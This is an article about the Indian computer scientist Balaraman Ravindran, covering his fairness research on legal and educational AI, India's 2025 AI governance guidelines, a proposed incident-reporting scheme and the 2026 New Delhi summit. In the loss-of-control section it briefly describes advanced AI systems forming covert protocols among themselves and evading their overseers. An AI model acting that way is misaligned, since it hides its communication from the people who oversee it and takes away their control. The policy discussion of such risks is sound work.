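# Balaraman Ravindran on AI risk and AI regulation in India

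## Ravindran's research on responsible AI and his seat on the international panel

Balaraman Ravindran is an Indian computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras (IIT Madras). He has worked for more than three decades on reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and error, using rewards and penalties to adjust its actions. According to his biography in *GC REAIM Commissioner*, from the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS), he is the founding head of the institute's Centre for Responsible AI (CeRAI), Robert Bosch Centre for Data Science and AI, and Wadhwani School of Data Science and AI.

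He also advises governments on AI. He chaired India's national task force on AI and cybersecurity, co-chaired a committee that suggested rules for AI in financial markets, and sat on a task force on AI in defence. CeRAI's *Advisory Activities* also lists him as a member of a Reserve Bank of India committee on AI in finance and a global commission on military AI, and as chair of the sub-committee that drafted India's AI governance guidelines. In February 2026 the United Nations appointed him to its new scientific panel on AI.

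### What he means by responsible AI

Responsible AI is research and practice aimed at making AI systems fair, explainable, robust, private and accountable in use. CeRAI also includes safety, trustworthiness and governance under the term, according to *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (Ravindran, Venkataraghavan and colleagues, 2026).

Ravindran was publicly discussing regulation by March 2023, a little over three months after ChatGPT came out. Nair (2023) interviewed him for the Indian news site Scroll in *How could AI be regulated without hobbling innovation?*, covering topics including the ethical use of AI, the need for rules and facial recognition. He set out his position more fully in a talk at a conference of Mozilla's Responsible Computing Challenge. Kumar summarised the talk for CeRAI in *Responsible Computing*. The summary is undated, but India was then still consulting on whether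 to set up an AI safety institute.

Ravindran says no single definition of fairness fits every sector. Gender is a key attribute in a health system but may not matter in one that grants loans on credit scores, so people from several disciplines have to set standards for each sector. Gender could still affect lending, though, because a model that is not given a person's gender can infer it from other information in the file. Ravindran's group had already seen something similar happen with religion.

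Ravindran compared an AI model to a car's engine. Just as a car also needs brakes and airbags, an AI system needs filters on its output, complete and accurate data, evaluation after release, a way to take feedback, and laws. Much of the work of safety therefore lies outside the model. This approach suits a bank or a court that has bought a model and wants to use it responsibly. It is less clearly sufficient if the worry is that nobody can stop the model, because these safeguards depend on someone being in control.

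He said that bias tests for India must cover caste, religion and language as well as race, which American researchers might concentrate on. He also said that a safety institute in India should be a knowledge hub that guides research and advises governments and regulators. Kumar illustrates the need for such advice with an Indian government advisory on watermarks for AI-generated content. Many experts said it would not work well, and the government withdrew it within days.

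### Bail and the penal code

In *Are Models Trained on Indian Legal Data Fair?*, Girhepuje, Goel and colleagues (2023), with Ravindran as last author, studied bail predictions. They drew 10,000 cases at random from more than 900,000 Hindi court documents from the state of Uttar Pradesh. Courts had refused bail in 64 per cent of the sample. The researchers reduced each case to seven features (five keywords and two crime categories) and trained a decision tree, a series of simple questions that leads to a prediction, to predict the bail decision. In cases with a Hindu or Muslim name among the keywords, they swapped the name for one from the other community and measured how much the predicted probability of refusal changed.

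The researchers chose a test in which a fair model would show no gap. The overall gap was 0.237 on a scale from 0 to 1. It was 0.48 for theft cases and 0.38 for dowry cases, compared with 0.071 for murder and 0.054 for drugs. The decision tree had no field for religion, but the names in its data were enough to produce the gap.

The direction of the bias varied too. In murder cases where the tree had predicted refusal, Hindu names usually changed the prediction to a grant more often than Muslim names did. In dowry cases where it had predicted a grant, Hindu names changed the prediction to a refusal more often. The tree seems to have learned which names go with which crimes, rather than a general preference for one community. But the counts are small (13 changes against 9 in one murder case) and hard to interpret without knowing how many names of each kind the researchers tried. Girhepuje and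 colleagues insist that none of this shows bias in the courts. Hindus are the majority in Uttar Pradesh, so the tree may have had more Hindu cases to learn from.

They give no accuracy figure for the tree, which matters because a model can treat everyone equally while being equally inaccurate for everyone. In *InSaAF*, Tripathi, Donakanti and colleagues (2024), again including Ravindran, built a measure to address this problem. They wrote about 74,000 prompts for large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots. Each prompt contains a section of the Indian Penal Code, a person with a stated identity, something the person did, and the question of whether the law applies. One example is whether the section on murder applies to a Marathi man who has planted a tree in a garden. They then repeat the same question with other identities, drawn from 32 regional groups, seven castes,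 six religions or two genders.

The researchers measured fairness as the share of question sets in which the model gives the same answer for every identity. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which falls towards zero when a model misses the cases where the law applies. Their Legal Safety Score is the harmonic mean of the two, an average that stays close to the lower number.

LLaMA-2, a model that Meta released in 2023, shows the reason for the Legal Safety Score. Before further training, it answered "no" to every question. The right answer was "yes" in only about 7 per cent of the question sets, so a model that always answers "no" is correct about 93 per cent of the time and perfectly even-handed, but LLaMA-2's Legal Safety Score was close to zero.

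Further training on questions of this kind raised the score for both LLaMA and LLaMA-2. It made little difference whether the training questions stated an identity or hid it, as the researchers did in some questions, following the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance". But the test questions followed the same template as the training questions, so the improvement may not extend far beyond it. The fairness measure is also much harder to satisfy for region than for gender. If one answer in a hundred deviated for reasons unrelated to identity, about 98 per cent of the gender sets would still be uniform, but only about 72 per cent of the regional ones. Tripathi and colleagues advise against using such models in legal work without human supervision.

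### Explanations, and where to study

The models tested in both legal papers are now outdated. In 2025 the group studied whether people should trust the reasons a model gives for its answer, a question that has dated less. *LExT* (Shailya, Rajpal and colleagues, 2025), which Ravindran co-wrote, scores explanations on plausibility (P) and faithfulness (F). Plausibility measures how close an explanation is to an expert's and how consistent it stays when the researchers repeat or reword the question. Faithfulness measures whether the model's answer depends on the reasons given. One test of faithfulness deletes the keywords that the model identified as essential and checks whether it then responds that it cannot answer. Another rewrites the explanation to support the opposite answer and checks whether the model's answer changes to match.

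The trust score is again a harmonic mean, 2PF / (P + F). In the paper's worked example, the question is whether surgeons may implant kidneys from elderly donors in young recipients. The explanation from Gemma, a small Google model, scores 0.87 for plausibility and 0.47 for faithfulness. Its trust score is 0.61, which is the plain average of 0.67 minus a penalty for the gap between the two scores. The penalty is the squared difference divided by twice their sum, 0.40² / (2 × 1.34), or about 0.06. The same explanation scored 0.89 on BERTScore, a standard measure of text similarity.

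Shailya and colleagues ran six models on two medical datasets, one of pain-management cases and one of questions from biomedical research.

| Model | Type | Plausibility (pain cases) | Faithfulness (pain cases) | Trust score (pain cases) | Trust score (research questions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | general | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Gemma | general | 0.79 | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.69 |
| Phi 3.5 | general | 0.71 | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.39 |
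| MMed-Llama3 | medical | 0.77 | 0.32 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| Biomistral | medical | 0.77 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Meditron | medical | 0.66 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.28 |

On each dataset, a general-purpose model scored highest, and medical training did not make explanations more trustworthy. Gemma scored 0.36 on one dataset and 0.69 on another, so a model's score on one dataset may not hold on another.

The plausibility column is less informative than it looks, and most of the useful information is in the faithfulness column. Half of the plausibility score is a consistency score, defined as one minus the variance of a set of similarity scores. Variance among numbers between 0 and 1 is nearly always small, and every model in the study scored at least 0.96 for consistency. Meditron's explanations scored 0.66 for plausibility on the pain cases despite scoring only 0.33 for correctness.

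The other 2025 study, *Where Should I Study?* by Shailya, Mishra and colleagues, with Ravindran as last author, is closer to the Mozilla talk. The team asked three small models to recommend universities for a master's degree to 360 invented students, who covered 40 nationalities, three genders and three economic classes. Between 52 and 80 per cent of the suggestions were in the United States and Britain. On a scale where 1 is the top of a world ranking, Mistral's suggestions averaged 0.96 for rich students and 0.57 for poor ones, although nothing in the prompts indicated a difference in ability.

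India scored zero for geographic representation in all three models. The score combines the share of a country's universities that a model names with the standing of those it names, and is zero if either part is zero. Two of the models named no Indian university. Llama 3.1 named about 2 per cent of them, or one of the 46 in the catalogue. India still scored zero when the prompt asked for universities "regionally accessible" to the student.

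The three models had only 7 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and the researchers caution that larger ones may behave differently. Some later evidence suggests that the weakness lasted. *Inspect India Evals* (2026) covers five models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The models did well on several safety tasks but worse on reasoning in several languages, social bias specific to India and Indian cultural knowledge. Neither study shows whether the largest commercial models share the fault.

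CeRAI's work extends beyond measuring models. *The Algorithmic–Human Manager*, by Omir Kumar and Krishnan Narayanan, is a study of how apps and human supervisors jointly manage gig workers in India, including delivery riders and platform drivers. It covers the workers' experience and how they negotiate with app-based management. CeRAI's *Launches at the Conclave on AI Governance* describes the study, a dataset of Indian stereotypes, a tool with more than 400 test cases for chatbots, and a proposal by Geetha Raju and Ravindran for reporting AI incidents in India.

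### Small models and the frontier

All the language models in Ravindran's papers above are open-weight, so anyone can download their trained parameters and run them. Researchers like such models for practical reasons. Tripathi and colleagues, for example, could not have retrained LLaMA if its weights had been closed. In November 2026 CeRAI turned a similar preference into a policy proposal. Ravindran and colleagues propose that public bodies in India first define what a task requires, then ask whether a rule or a form would be enough, and only then choose the smallest model that meets the requirement. They also propose that people keep making the consequential decisions. In one of their examples, a decision tree diagnoses a crop disease from soil data, and a small language model expresses the diagnosis in conversational Tamil.

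They contrast this with a race to build frontier models. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, but they point out that there is no agreed definition. Some writers also require that the model be capable of severe harm, some governments define it by the amount of computing used in training, and some critics call the term hype that distracts from actual harms.

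The case for small models rests partly on cost and partly on a claim that narrower systems are often easier to interpret and govern. The group's own results complicate the second claim. The models that passed over India's universities were small, and medically trained models gave worse explanations of their own answers than general ones did. Ravindran and colleagues concede that a system can be "efficient yet unjust", and want developers to report performance for each language and group instead of a single average. Such reporting will expose a bad model, but it cannot guarantee that a good small one exists. They also accept that the expensive work on capability happens in a few large models, from which small ones then learn, so the cheaper approach still depends on frontier models.

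They say India should adopt defences that others have already tested against the AI-related cyber threats every country faces, and save its limited effort for risks specific to India.

### The Expert Advisory Panel

The International AI Safety Report covers the shared threats. Governments began the series at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023, and Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs it. Governments and international bodies nominate the members of the Expert Advisory Panel, which advises him. Ravindran appears as India's nominee in both the interim report of May 2024, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), and the first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025).

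The panel can influence the report but does not control it. In 2024 Bengio thanked its members for shaping the scope at the start and later commenting on the full draft. For the 2026 edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe the panel's contribution as "technical feedback only" and say that the panel endorses no particular policy. The writers had full discretion over the text.

Ravindran probably still held the seat when that edition came out in February 2026. The British government's list of panel members for the *International AI Safety Report*, updated in July 2025 while the edition was in preparation, lists him as India's member. But membership changed after that. Australia's seat was vacant on the July list, and the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2026* (2025) names Liming Zhu as the Australian member. The 2026 edition lists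 India among the nominating countries but does not name their nominees.

The 2025 edition had a section on bias, the subject Ravindran knows best. For the 2026 edition, the writers narrowed the scope to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities and left bias, privacy and copyright to other assessments, such as the UN panel's.

Ravindran's seat on the panel is poor evidence of which of the report's conclusions he accepts. The experts behind the 2024 and 2025 editions wrote that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major", and the 2026 edition carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of any individual adviser. India's nomination does show that the government wanted his comments on the drafts.

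## 2025: drafting India's AI governance guidelines

Ravindran could only comment on the international report, but in India he led the drafting of the AI governance guidelines. In 2023 the government set up an advisory group on AI under its Principal Scientific Adviser. The group formed a subcommittee on governance, whose members included Ravindran, Debjani Ghosh and Sharad Sharma. According to a press report reposted by SFIT Library (2025), the subcommittee was formed on 9 November 2023 with Ravindran as its head.

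The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) published the subcommittee's draft for comment in January 2025 and received more than 2,500 submissions. In their joint submission, Dhirubhai Ambani University and RegHorizon (2025) asked for clearer rules on reporting AI incidents and a wider range of people on the proposed coordinating committee.

In July 2025 MeitY appointed a drafting committee, chaired by Ravindran, to review the comments and write the final text. Ghosh and Sharma joined him again. The other members included officials from MeitY and the telecommunications department, the technology lawyer Rahul Matthan and the policy researcher Amlan Mohanty. No member's listed affiliation is a consumer or civil-rights group. The Principal Scientific Adviser, Ajay Kumar Sood, unveiled the guidelines on 5 November 2025 and summed up their spirit as "Do No Harm", according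 to News On AIR's *MeitY Unveils India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025).

### Seven principles and no new law

The *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) are based on seven principles, or sutras: trust, people first, innovation over restraint, fairness and equity, accountability, systems that people can understand, and safety, resilience and sustainability. The third, innovation over restraint, is the most contentious. The committee wrote that, all other things being equal, "responsible innovation should be prioritised over cautionary restraint". That condition leaves regulators plenty of room, since disputes about risky systems are usually about whether other things are equal.

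Ravindran's drafting committee adapted the principles from the August 2025 report of the Reserve Bank of India's FREE-AI committee, which wrote a framework for AI in finance. Ravindran sat on that committee too, but it reported as a body, so his contribution is hard to isolate. The FREE-AI committee's proposals included a sample *AI Incident Reporting Form* (RBI, 2025), on which a bank records the model involved, any outside vendor, who was affected and a rough estimate of the impact. The FREE-AI committee also asked regulators to tolerate first-time or one-off errors. The drafting committee noted this advice but added that the rule of law comes first.

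The drafting committee concluded that "a separate law to regulate AI is not needed" at this stage. It preferred to have each sector's regulators govern uses of AI rather than the underlying technology. For example, criminal and information-technology law already covers deepfakes that impersonate someone, and the data protection act covers training on personal data without consent.

The committee did find gaps in existing law. The law against prenatal sex selection needs a review because AI models that read medical scans could reveal the sex of a foetus. The Information Technology Act of 2000 defines "intermediary" broadly enough to include cyber cafés. The Act protects intermediaries from liability for other people's content, but that protection probably does not extend to many systems that generate content themselves. On copyright, the committee favoured letting developers mine text and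 data for training, with protections for rights holders, and left the details to another government committee.

Work by members of the drafting committee casts some doubt on how far existing law can cover AI. Avinash Agarwal, a telecommunications official on the committee, argued with a co-author that algorithmic bias and unpredictable behaviour in telecom networks fall outside traditional cybersecurity and data protection rules (Agarwal and Nene, 2025, *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy*). Ravindran co-wrote a CeRAI working paper questioning whether the Consumer Protection Act can assign responsibility when AI products cause harm, as reported in ThePrint's *Who is liable if AI causes you harm?* (2026). The guidelines rely on consumer law, among other existing laws.

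### Computing power and Indian models

Much of the document is about getting AI built and used. In *Did India's AI Summit Get Safety Right?* (Singh and Ravindran, 2026), a podcast from the think tank Carnegie India, Ravindran later said the guidelines are as much about enablement as about regulation. The IndiaAI Mission is the government's programme for computing power, models, data, skills and safe use, and the committee wants it to widen access to all of these.

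By the end of August 2025 the Mission was offering startups and researchers more than 38,000 GPUs, the chips used to train and run AI models, at subsidised rates. It was also supporting four startups building Indian foundation models. The Mission covers up to 25 per cent of their computing costs, with 40 per cent of that support given as grants and 60 per cent in exchange for equity.

The committee also gives a safety reason for this spending. Developers need representative Indian test data to check whether a system is fair in India, and computing power to test safeguards for a very large population. Ravindran's own studies of caste, religion and region illustrate the need for such data. The committee encourages smaller, "lightweight" models too, a preference he and his colleagues developed further in their 2026 proposal on frugal AI.

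### Loss of control

The committee divides the risks of AI into six groups: malicious use, bias and discrimination, lack of transparency, systemic risks such as market concentration, loss of control, and threats to national security. It gives loss of control its own short section, and recommends that a person be able to review or override an AI system at critical decision points. For systems that act too fast for human review, such as those used in high-speed trading, the committee suggests circuit breakers and automatic limits. It also warns that advanced systems could create covert protocols among themselves or collaborate in ways that cause "disruptive loss of control".

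These measures suit a trading system or a power grid whose operator can still switch the AI off, but they offer less protection against a model that can evade its overseers. The committee proposes no test that a frontier model must pass before release, and it does not mention biological weapons or human extinction in its six risk groups.

The committee's approach to evidence also gives more weight to familiar harms. It wants India's risk framework to rest on empirical evidence of harm, and tells regulators to prioritise "real and present harm" or threats to life, livelihood or well-being. Counting past incidents works for frequent harms such as biased loan decisions, but gives little warning of a catastrophe that has not happened before. To address this, the committee proposes foresight research, scenario planning and simulation exercises, though it does not say what finding would trigger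 new rules.

### The case for self-regulation

The guidelines rely heavily on voluntary commitments. Mohanty had argued for such commitments in a CeRAI paper that spring, before joining the drafting committee. Ravindran is not an author of the paper, but he spoke at its launch on 15 April, according to CeRAI's *Making AI Self-Regulation Work in India*.

Under Mohanty's strict definition of self-regulation, firms join voluntarily, take on no legal obligations and face no civil or criminal penalties if they fail to comply. The approach suits a government that wants growth from AI, because firms can adapt commitments to India's languages and social divisions, and regulators can concentrate on the riskiest uses. It also gives the government evidence of how firms behave, which it can use if it later writes binding rules.

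Firms need a reason to keep voluntary commitments that nobody can enforce. Mohanty proposes incentives, such as making these commitments a condition of public contracts, IndiaAI grants, or entry to a regulatory sandbox, where firms can test products under relaxed rules. Transparency reports, outside certification and scrutiny by competitors would add pressure. The evidence comes from interviews with more than a dozen anonymous experts and a survey of policy literature, so it is more informative about what people in Indian AI policy want than about whether self-regulation changes what firms do.

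The incentives are also in tension with the definition, because a company that depends on government contracts is hardly free to refuse a commitment that those contracts require. The drafting committee adopted Mohanty's six risk groups and most of the accountability measures, but it left public contracts and IndiaAI grants out of its examples of incentives, which are sandbox access, public recognition, technical help and venture capital for responsible firms. Omitting them keeps the scheme more clearly voluntary but gives up some of the government's strongest leverage.

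Mohanty was more explicit than the committee about catastrophic risk. In the paper, Mohanty argues that chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats will probably need binding rules, but that superintelligence may need no regulation yet because the risks are unclear and there is no tangible evidence of harm.

In Mohanty's account, civil-society groups call self-regulation self-serving and doubt that it will change harmful behaviour without accountability. They point to companies' record on personal data and on bias against marginalised groups, and to how little companies disclose about risks in individual countries. Many accept voluntary measures for some purposes, provided that binding rules operate alongside them. Pattanaik (2026), in *From Guidelines to Law*, argues for an AI law that borrows the EU's risk-based design and holds the state to the same standard as business. Company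 pledges do not bind India's public bodies, which run welfare, policing and the courts.

The committee replies that voluntary measures come first and that some may become mandatory as the industry matures. It also accepts that high-risk uses in areas such as health and finance may need additional safeguards. In December 2025 the government went further, stating that the guidelines "do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI systems" (Press Information Bureau, 2025). But the guidelines are recommendations, and sector regulators have to do any enforcing under existing laws. India also had no agreed classification of high-risk AI systems at the time, and the committee had only just recommended one.

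### Building the law into the technology

A techno-legal approach builds legal requirements into technology, so that "digital architecture enforces what law requires", as the committee puts it. The main example is the Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture (DEPA), an Indian system first used in the financial sector. When someone agrees to share data, DEPA issues a digital consent token, and the data can be shared only as that consent allows. The committee suggests adapting DEPA to AI training data, which would make the use of personal data easier to audit.

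The committee also notes that privacy-protecting techniques can make a model perform worse on some benchmarks, and that DEPA has little effect on what a model does after training. A model trained entirely on data that people agreed to share could still discriminate against them. The committee therefore wants bias audits, transparency rules and sector regulation in addition to DEPA.

Ravindran made the same point in the 2026 podcast, saying that the guidelines are not entirely techno-legal because "the technology is not there yet". They therefore also have to rely on self-regulation, voluntary commitments and incident reporting.

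### What happens when an AI system fails

The committee recommends a national database of AI incidents, fed by local databases that regulators or other authorised bodies would run. A month before the guidelines came out, Raju and Ravindran (2025), in *AI Incident Reporting Framework for India*, had described how such a system could work. They want an independent ombudsman to run it. One of the settings they discuss is facial recognition that verifies the identity of elderly pensioners in rural areas. Suppose the system starts rejecting genuine pensioners, who then lose their payments. The case would go through six steps:

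1. **Identification.** Software searches news stories, court filings and other databases for incidents, and people can also report them. Pensioners may not know that AI is involved, so Raju and Ravindran propose a public register of the AI systems that government uses.
2. **Reporting.** A pensioner can use a website or WhatsApp in a regional language. For people with little digital access, the authors add a toll-free voice line and local helpers. The agency running the system must report the failure itself if the system counts as high-risk.
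3. **Assessment.** An analyst checks the report, though the pensioner does not have to supply proof. The analyst then classifies the harm and rates its severity, considering the number of people affected and how fast the problem is spreading. An editor removes personal details, and a managing editor approves the entry.
4. **Publication.** The case enters the public database without the name of the pensioner or the agency. The agency and its regulator receive a note describing it.
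5. **Response.** The agency posts an alert on its own website and reports what it has done. Raju and Ravindran discuss a similar real case, nH Predict, an American algorithm that denied insurance claims from elderly people and overrode doctors' recommendations. They say it called for a rapid, mandatory response, such as restricting the algorithm and reimbursing those affected.
6. **Resolution.** The incident team reviews the response and decides with the regulator when to close the case, or to reopen it. A pensioner who gets no remedy from the agency can take the complaint to a national body.

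The deadlines for acknowledging, announcing and answering an incident are still placeholders (N, M and M+K days). The promise of anonymity for the agency is weak, since the agency has to announce the incident on its own website. The pensioner would also have to wait, because reporting would start within a closed community of developers and trusted organisations, then extend to mandatory and voluntary reports from companies, and only then to reports from citizens.

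Raju and Ravindran want stricter reporting rules than the committee Ravindran chaired. They criticise existing databases for relying on voluntary reports, which leads to under-reporting. They want a law requiring all AI providers to disclose risks and incidents, so that regulators could fine those responsible or shut a system down. The guidelines instead encourage organisations to report their own failures "without the threat of penalties". This may well bring in more reports from honest firms, but it does not require reluctant firms to report.

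The framework also goes further on catastrophic risk. Its definition of an incident includes AI that helps develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. On its severity scale for physical harm, 100 to one million deaths is catastrophic, and anything above that is an "AI disaster" posing an existential threat to humanity. This is a loose use of "existential", since a million deaths would be far short of extinction. The framework also has a category for near misses, which could reveal some dangers before anyone is hurt.

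### From guidelines towards a law

On 13 April 2026 the government set up the two main bodies the committee had proposed, with some changes. The committee wanted a coordinating group under the Principal Scientific Adviser, with sector regulators among its members. MeitY's *Constitution of AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG)* (2026) makes the IT minister chair and includes no sector regulators. Nadkarni, in *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, reports that their absence has raised questions about how complete the structure is, a fair concern because the guidelines leave enforcement to those regulators. The group also has new duties to assess AI's effects on the labour market in advance and to sort uses of AI into "deploy", "pilot" and "defer".

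Ravindran sits on the second body, the Technology and Policy Expert Committee, which advises the group on new AI capabilities, risks and gaps in regulation. MeitY's *Constitution of Technology and Policy Expert Committee (TPEC)* (2026) lists him as a member under the ministry's secretary, alongside the director of IIT Gandhinagar and representatives of three industry associations. Civil-society groups have no seat. The committee gives him a formal channel to the government, but its role is only advisory. Tech Observer's *MeitY Forms Expert Panel to Guide India's AI Governance Framework* (2026) notes that final decisions rest with the governance group and the ministries.

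Other parts of the plan have moved at different speeds. Binding rules on AI-generated content took effect on 20 February 2026 under existing information-technology law, much as the committee had envisaged. They require platforms to detect and label this content, and to restrict it when it is harmful. The government launched a handbook on DEPA for AI training at the end of October, according to Hindustan Times' *Govt rolls out data-sharing framework to boost AI training while protecting privacy* (2026). But by early October the copyright committee had still not prepared its second paper, which was due in February, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026).

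The largest change concerns the decision against a separate law. By late April, the new governance group was preparing to argue for a single legal framework for AI companies (Aryan, 2026, *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies*). In July, the ministry's secretary, S. Krishnan, who wrote the guidelines' foreword, said that existing laws had dealt with the first problems but India might need dedicated legislation as risks evolved (Rakesh Kumar, 2026, *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns*). On 23 October, the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said that AI's risks now warranted a law (EconoTimes, 2026, *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks*).

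This is consistent with the guidelines, which rejected a law only "at this stage" and listed new laws among their long-term steps. But the minister reached that step in less than a year. On 8 October he promised to publish a consultation paper within a month. It was still unpublished on 6 December, and the ministry attributed the delay to developments in advanced AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026).

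## 2026: the India AI Impact Summit, the UN panel and access to frontier models

A month after India published its guidelines, Ravindran was preparing advice for other governments as chair of the working group on Safe and Trusted AI. It was one of seven working groups for the fourth global AI summit, which India was due to host in New Delhi in February 2026. CeRAI and the IndiaAI Mission held a preparatory conclave in Chennai on 10 and 11 December 2025. According to the Press Information Bureau's *IIT Madras and IndiaAI Mission to Host Global Conclave* (2025), the aim was to turn safety principles into practice. IIT Madras (2025) reported that the second day included a closed-door meeting of the working group and a panel on an "AI Safety Commons" for the Global South (lower- and middle-income countries).

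Brazil and Japan supplied the co-chairs. In the June 2026 podcast, Singh and Ravindran discussed how the group worked. Only governments and international organisations took part. Ravindran said that the three chairs agreed from the first day that regulation should not stifle AI adoption, and that they argued about wording and mechanisms but never about substance.

### The Trusted AI Commons

By February the AI Safety Commons had become the Trusted AI Commons, a repository of resources for checking AI systems. These include benchmarks, auditing tools, methods for reducing bias, and guides to red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. According to the framework, as quoted in CPPR's *India AI Summit*, a commentary from an Indian think tank, countries broadly agree on the principles of responsible AI, but putting them into practice "remains constrained by limited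 mechanisms for implementation" and by unequal access to resources and expertise. Any country may take the resources it needs and adapt them to its own rules. India is to host a small secretariat, and an informal steering group is to meet twice a year.

A hypothetical case shows what such a resource might contain. Suppose an Indian state wants a chatbot to advise pregnant women in Santali, a language of eastern India with far less digital text than Hindi. The worst mistake would be to reassure a woman who needs a hospital. A test could work like this:

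1. Santali-speaking midwives write 200 messages in the words their patients use. Half describe danger signs, such as heavy bleeding, and half describe ordinary discomforts.
2. The midwives write an English version of each message. They also vary the script of the Santali ones, since people may type the language in its own Ol Chiki script or in Bengali or Latin letters.
3. Testers count the emergencies in which the chatbot fails to send the woman to hospital. They count false alarms too, because a chatbot that referred everyone would miss nothing and overwhelm the clinics.
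4. They compare the two languages. Say the chatbot misses 4 of the 100 emergencies in English and 15 of the 100 in Santali.

An average could hide that gap. If 95 per cent of the emergencies in a supplier's own test were in English and the rest in Santali, the overall miss rate would be 4.55 per cent (0.95 × 4 + 0.05 × 15). The number of messages also matters. With 15 misses in 100 emergencies, the true rate in Santali could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 23 per cent, and even with no misses in 100, it could still be about 3 per cent.

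A health ministry elsewhere could reuse the scoring method and the list of danger signs and replace only the messages, but someone would have to pay the midwives. Ravindran said in June that the Commons had not received enough funding to do development work, so for now it will collect other people's resources and make them easier to find. He hopes that this will reveal gaps and attract research to fill them. Until then, the Commons can offer least for the languages that most need tests, because few tests exist in those languages. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, may help. Its *Summary statement of the GPAI Co-Chairs* (2026) includes a plan to expand the OECD's catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI and contribute to the Commons.

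Basu (2026), in *What India’s Push for Global Digital Repositories Tells Us*, is sceptical of such projects. India has also promoted repositories for digital public services and cybersecurity, and Basu argues that they let it lead the Global South without taking positions that might upset a partner. The repositories are useful to poorer countries, but listing a good practice does not provide the technology or money to adopt it. Basu also wants repositories to record criticism of the systems they display. Basu treats the Trusted AI Commons together with the Global AI Impact Commons, a separate collection of AI success stories. The point about criticism applies mainly to the latter, while the point about money applies to both. Ravindran largely shares the concern about money and wants the next summit, in Geneva in 2027, to commit more resources to following up on its results.

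### The guidance note

The working group also produced a guidance note on AI governance. It lists the issues that a national AI policy should cover, including regulation, skills and computing power, and leaves each country to decide how to address them. The group started from a draft that borrowed principles from India's own guidelines, which Ravindran describes as one example of how a country might turn the note into a national policy.

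He gives two reasons for not prescribing rules. Almost none of the countries that supported the note would have accepted them, and he thinks global prescriptions do not work because every country has its own concerns. The second reason is convincing for matters such as caste bias or language, which differ from place to place, but weaker for dangers that cross borders, because one country's lax rules can harm people in another.

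Carnegie India says that 22 countries endorsed the note. CPPR says that 22 countries and UNICEF endorsed the Commons, and lists Brazil, Canada, France, Japan, Nigeria, Singapore and the UK among them. The United States was not among them. Both may be describing the same endorsement, since the summit declaration presents the note as part of the Commons.

Ravindran also said that nobody had really produced this kind of guiding document before. That is debatable, because UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI had already set out policy areas for national governments.

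### Did the summit sideline safety?

The first summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023, was about the dangers of frontier AI. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) counts references to "AI safety" in each summit's declaration and finds 15 at Bletchley, 14 at Seoul, 6 at Paris and none at New Delhi. Ravindran's group had "Safe and Trusted AI" in its name, but the matching part of the New Delhi declaration (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2026) is headed "Secure and Trusted AI". Its two short paragraphs cover security, voluntary industry measures, technical solutions, policies that enable innovation, and the Commons.

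Critics thought this left out too much. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on catastrophic risk, told Nolan that delegates had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control "with greater urgency than ever", but only in the corridors (*India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, 2026). Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, complained that there was no meaningful declaration (Free Malaysia Today, *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI*, 2026). *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says* (Perrigo, 2026) describes the event as a trade fair as much as a diplomatic meeting.

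Brakel's complaint needs one qualification, because IndiaAI's *Key Outcomes* includes a document on AI and child safety. But none of the titles listed there mentions loss of control or national security.

Ravindran replied that more than 60 per cent of the summit's events were about "access, safety, cross-border collaboration, and related matters", all of which he considers part of developing and deploying AI safely. He offered the figure as an estimate, and the category is very broad. Access could include a session on cheap computing power, for example. A session on "trusted AI" might have little to do with the dangers discussed at Bletchley. The Week's *How do you make AI trustworthy for large-scale usage?* (2026) describes one at which companies shared practical lessons from deploying AI. Other events did address those dangers. NewKerala's *Industry Leaders Chart Frontier AI Safety Path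 at Delhi Summit* covers an evening on frontier safety at a Delhi hotel, one of three that AI Safety Connect held during the summit.

Ravindran is counting discussions and Brakel is criticising the official outcome, so both could be right and an exact count would not settle their dispute.

Ravindran also defends the change of emphasis. He thinks that opening with existential risk would have been the wrong way to address countries that hope to use AI for basic health care and education. He prefers "trust" to "safety" because it is broader, requiring both that AI be safe and that people see it as safe. But people could also trust AI that is not safe, such as a persuasive but unreliable medical chatbot.

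The change of wording may have helped diplomatically. Ninety countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund endorsed the declaration. They included China and Russia, as well as the United States and Britain, which had both refused to sign in Paris. Singh and colleagues credit India with balancing very different approaches to AI. But the declaration is not binding, and the head of the American delegation, Michael Kratsios, said at the summit that the United States "totally" rejected global governance of AI.

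### What the companies promised

Thirteen AI developers also signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon among them, and Indian companies such as Sarvam AI and BharatGen. The signatories agreed to publish anonymised, aggregated findings on how people use their systems, and to improve testing in underrepresented languages and cultures.

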